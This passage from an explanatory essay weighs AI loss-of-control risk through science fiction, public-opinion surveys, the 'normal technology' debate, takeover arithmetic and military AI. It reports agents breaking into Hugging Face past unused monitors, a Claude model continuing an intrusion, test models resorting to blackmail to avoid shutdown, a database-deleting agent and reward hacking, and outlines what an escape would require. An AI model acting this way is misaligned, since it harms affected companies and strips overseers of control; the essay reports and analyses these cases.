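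The table doesn't fit the better stories, though. Skynet is software, and it is dangerous because people connected it to weapons. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer links up with its Soviet counterpart, and together they take over the world to prevent war, the goal their makers gave them. The computers pursue this goal competently, but their makers specified it badly, so the film is much closer to what researchers mean by misalignment than *The Terminator* is.

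HAL comes closer still. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001*, HAL's designers built it to give accurate information, and its superiors then ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew. Killing the crew would end the conflict between these instructions. OpenAI's agents also faced demands that they could not all meet, because many of their tasks had no solution within the rules. Hatred isn't needed to explain either case. But HAL's behaviour has one dramatic cause, while the attack on Hugging Face also depended on a shared message board, weak security and monitors that nobody had switched on.

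Films may also affect AI systems directly, since developers train language models on text that includes plenty of science fiction. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, call these models "plot extenders", meaning that they continue whatever story the preceding text has begun. If so, a model that learns in a test that it will be shut down might resort to blackmail partly because machines in stories behave that way. Anthropic has reduced such behaviour by training models on documents about its principles and stories of well-behaved AI, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

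### What films do to people's beliefs

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 to find out whether frightening images turn people against AI. Participants read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. Some also saw pictures of voice assistants, real household robots, or two film villains, Ultron and a Terminator.

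The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, though seeing a picture once can't reproduce the effect of growing up with such films. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains and read the warning, and highest (2.70) among those who saw the voice assistants and read the hopeful message. These were the two most extreme of 16 groups, so the usual effect was smaller. A score of 2 meant neither support nor opposition, so even the least supportive group leaned slightly in favour of AI.

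The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested whether the phrase "killer robots" makes people more opposed to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a further human decision. In their survey of 1,000 Americans, described in Good Authority, using the phrase did not increase opposition. Answering questions about science-fiction films first also made no difference for most people. People who had seen a lot of these films were more opposed, especially if the film questions came first, but they were a small minority. Most participants who explained their opposition gave moral or practical reasons and did not mention films. Carpenter concludes elsewhere that campaigners are drawing on a fear of these weapons that people already have, not creating it.

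Viewing habits are weak evidence of how films affect opinion, because people who already worry about machines may choose to watch films about them. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues used a panel survey to examine changes in opinion and found that science-fiction viewing predicted a change in support for AI only under certain conditions.

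Films seem to have more influence on what people can imagine. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 Hungarian students, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of the eight had referred to it anyway.

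Most of the students thought the films exaggerated real problems, and they typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may dismiss a genuine concern because it resembles a film plot. The students were a small group from one city, so the interviews can't show how common this is. Still, a film could make people complacent in this way without making anyone more afraid.

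Robots dominate news pictures about AI less than critics often suggest, at least in Germany. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from articles about AI in six German newspapers and magazines and found that people appeared more often than robots. They also cite an automated study of online news from 2015 to 2019 in which robots were the most common kind of image, so how much robots dominate depends on the publications.

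Scholars may be influenced by fiction too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, traces today's debates about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s, and to Vernor Vinge in particular. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that humanlike and speculative ideas of AI prevailed. Many authors linked loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness, and few considered who owns the computers or who would deploy the systems.

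This is a fair criticism of papers that make consciousness the turning point, because an agent can delete a database without being aware of anything. But Bareis and colleagues collected their papers in September 2024, before the incidents of 2026, and left out technical reports that had not appeared in indexed journals. An idea's origin in fiction also doesn't make it false, and the mathematics of delay and cascades doesn't depend on Vinge's novels.

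### Accidents, large failures and permanent loss

Films about killer robots usually go straight to the end of the world. Unpredictability alone is harmless, as when a chatbot writes a different poem each time. Each more serious outcome requires further assumptions.

A system can cause a harmful accident if it merely has access to something valuable and nobody corrects it in time. Replit's agent had access to a live database, and Knight Capital's router had access to the stock market. Such accidents have already happened, so the only doubt is how often they will happen and how much damage they will do.

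Large failures that people can reverse happen only if a problem spreads and automatic limits are missing or ineffective. One fault might affect many systems that share a model, a failure might set off others, or a single system might control something on which millions of people depend. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay generally sceptical of catastrophe, gives the example of an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes an enormous loss of data. Recovery would depend on backups and on people who still knew how to manage without the agent. The Flash Crash of 2010 is a partial precedent, although the trading programs could not resist the people who stopped them.

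Permanent loss of control requires correction to fail for good, not just to come late. To cause this by resisting, AI systems would need several things that erratic behaviour does not supply. They would need lasting harmful aims, the ability to defeat repeated attempts to stop them, and somewhere to keep running. They would also have to keep people working at the power stations and chip factories they depend on, or replace them.

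People could also lose control passively, by handing too many decisions to AI. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* describes this as far more likely than a Terminator-style rebellion. Every step might be predictable, but people would have to keep ceding control despite accidents, and lose the skills or institutions they would need to take it back.

A temporary failure could also do permanent harm. If an automated system helped start a nuclear war, people could not undo the war even if they regained control of the system the next day. This scenario requires less of the AI than a takeover does, but people would first have to give it a role in decisions about weapons of mass destruction.

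Because the assumptions differ, small incidents are better evidence for some of these outcomes than for others. An agent that wipes one company's database could plausibly wipe a thousand if more companies used it. But that doesn't show that agents could keep running for years while governments tried to shut them down. In *'Warning shots' for AI*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours accepts that the 2026 incidents did little damage but thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. That forecast depends mainly on how much more capable AI becomes.

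Damage is also a poor measure of how much control people have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* instead uses warning levels from 0, normal operation, to 5, where the mechanisms of control are fundamentally compromised. On a scale like this, agents that defeated every safeguard would be a serious warning even if they then did no harm. In 2025 the institute ran two simulations of an emergency at an AI laboratory and concluded that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

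### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The best-known sceptical argument comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI can surprise people but reject the conclusion that this leads to catastrophe. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

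They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might take the order too literally and ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then switch it off and redesign it, so it would never get the chance to turn the world into paperclips, as a machine whose only goal is to make them does in a famous thought experiment. A dangerous system that did get through would still face other barriers, such as financial controls and secure computer networks.

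The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users, not the most careful ones, determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but the project cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. In July 2025, an update led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler". Its owner briefly withdrew it, and millions of people kept using it afterwards.

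The attack on Hugging Face exposed a different gap in the argument. The agents had not earned anyone's trust by doing smaller jobs, because OpenAI was still testing them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that they paid too little attention to the dangers of development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

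Kapoor and Narayanan still think much of their argument has held up. The rogue agents were bad at hiding what they did, and the public learned of their behaviour while they were still far from doing serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this pattern to continue, which would give companies and governments time to respond. They regard the incidents mainly as security failures and would put more money into controlling agents than into aligning them. This is a reasonable reading of the July incidents, since known methods would probably have prevented the attack. But warnings help only if people act on them, and OpenAI restarted its tests after some of its staff had seen agents using a message board.

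The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that it will work against much more capable systems. It compares the problem to espionage. A firm can protect itself from ordinary criminals with good passwords, but an intelligence agency facing a rival state must also worry about its own staff's loyalty. Similarly, people would be safer with a superintelligence that did not want to defeat their safeguards. This reply depends on AI becoming so capable that ordinary defences no longer matter, which is the main point the two sides dispute.

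### Whether a speculative risk deserves preparation

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements removed the uncertainty. They argue that nuclear war is different because we could not learn from any measurement today whether one will happen.

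The AI Futures Project answers that the boundary is not so clear. Forecasters on Metaculus also disagree about nuclear war. A quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. The project also recalls that in early March 2020, some commentators treated a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative to act on because nobody had proved that the virus would spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan.

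The asteroid example supports both sides. It was sensible to measure the orbit before building anything to deflect the asteroid, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on research. But astronomers took the 2% chance of impact seriously while they were measuring. They could also expect their measurements years before the impact, whereas research on AI may not give a clear answer in time.

### Whether people are the greater danger

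Other sceptics think warnings about rogue machines distract from what people do with AI. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, says that AI's problems are widespread and multiplying but that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that talk of rogue minds misdirects public concern and the law. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the more important dangers include mass surveillance, inequality and the concentration of power, because people and organisations will use AI to pursue their own interests.

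These harms don't require assumptions about superintelligence, and some are already happening. That is a good reason to deal with them, but not a reason to think that loss of control is unlikely. Each danger can also make the other worse. For example, a criminal who releases a swarm of hacking agents has misused AI, and may then be unable to call them back.

Many defences, such as better computer security, work against both human thieves and escaped AI agents. Other policies involve a trade-off, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. If many people can obtain powerful models, no small group of companies controls them all, but nobody can recall the models if they turn out to be dangerous. Restricting them to a few companies makes them easier to monitor but gives those companies more power. Governments therefore have to judge which danger is greater.

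### Whether erratic machines could take power

Hägele and colleagues' "hot mess" findings suggest that AI systems will sometimes fail by becoming incoherent, and systems that fail this way may be too disorganised to take over anything. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect agents trained to maximise a single score to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. One such agent, in a boat-racing game, went round in circles hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race.

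The argument is strongest for long plans. Suppose a takeover needs 20 steps and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each one. It then has only a 12% chance of completing them all. If it can retry each failed step once, its chance rises to 82%. If it can still retry, but overseers notice half of the first failures and stop it when they do, its chance falls to 32%. These numbers are invented, but they show that erratic behaviour protects people mainly when mistakes are hard to repair or somebody is watching for them. Erratic behaviour also does not protect against accidents, since they don't require a plan.

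Archer and Suhendra object to the idea of rogue AI itself. They argue that a system intelligent enough to handle any situation would also notice when carrying out an order literally had become absurd. In their view, a system that doesn't notice has limited intelligence, and they interpret the attack on Hugging Face this way.

But a system can notice a problem without caring about it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had broken into a real company and continued, and one of OpenAI's agents hesitated over harming real infrastructure before it carried on. Archer and Suhendra could reply that neither had truly reconsidered its plan. Even so, systems with that limitation broke into other companies' computers, so they can be unsafe even if they aren't fully intelligent.

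People who warn of the danger usually argue that a system can be coherent and competent and have the wrong goal without bearing anyone ill will. The physicist Stephen Hawking said that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", and compared people to ants whose hill stands where engineers want to build a reservoir. The engineers would flood the hill without hating the ants. This answers the objection that machines can't be dangerous because they have no feelings, but it doesn't establish that developers will build such a system, or that its goal will be far enough from ours to matter.

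The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, lists both among the predictions that events have overturned or soon will. Both skills would help a system that was trying to gain power, but having them would not give it a reason to try.

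### Real weapons and the speed of war

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay. This is a large omission, because armed forces deliberately build machines that can kill. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who helped draft the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, warned of a "flash war" in *Army of None* (2018). Two countries' automated systems might respond to each other so quickly that fighting escalated before either government decided it should.

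If each side answered an attack with one 20% larger, the thirtieth response would be more than 200 times the size of the original attack. At one response a day, leaders would have a month to intervene, but at one every ten seconds they would have five minutes. Stock exchanges can pause trading for everyone after a flash crash, but nobody has that authority over two armies. Because each side keeps its software secret, the two sides also can't test beforehand how their systems will interact.

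Nobody has documented a flash war, and governments have strong reasons to keep control of their own forces, but simpler accidents have already killed people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistakenly shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The crews had very little time to question the system's output. Neither accident involved a machine rebelling or set off a wider exchange of fire.

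The United States and Israel began a war against Iran in February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American officials quoted in the press have blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

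Palantir denies there is any evidence against its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Maven helps people to choose targets, so the Minab strike is not evidence that a robot decided to kill. With seven people on duty at all times, a team could have spent ten minutes checking each of a thousand targets in a day, so speed alone did not make human review impossible. But reviewers who rely on the same outdated information as the software can approve the same mistake. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell how much of the fault lay with the data, the software or the people who approved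 the strike.
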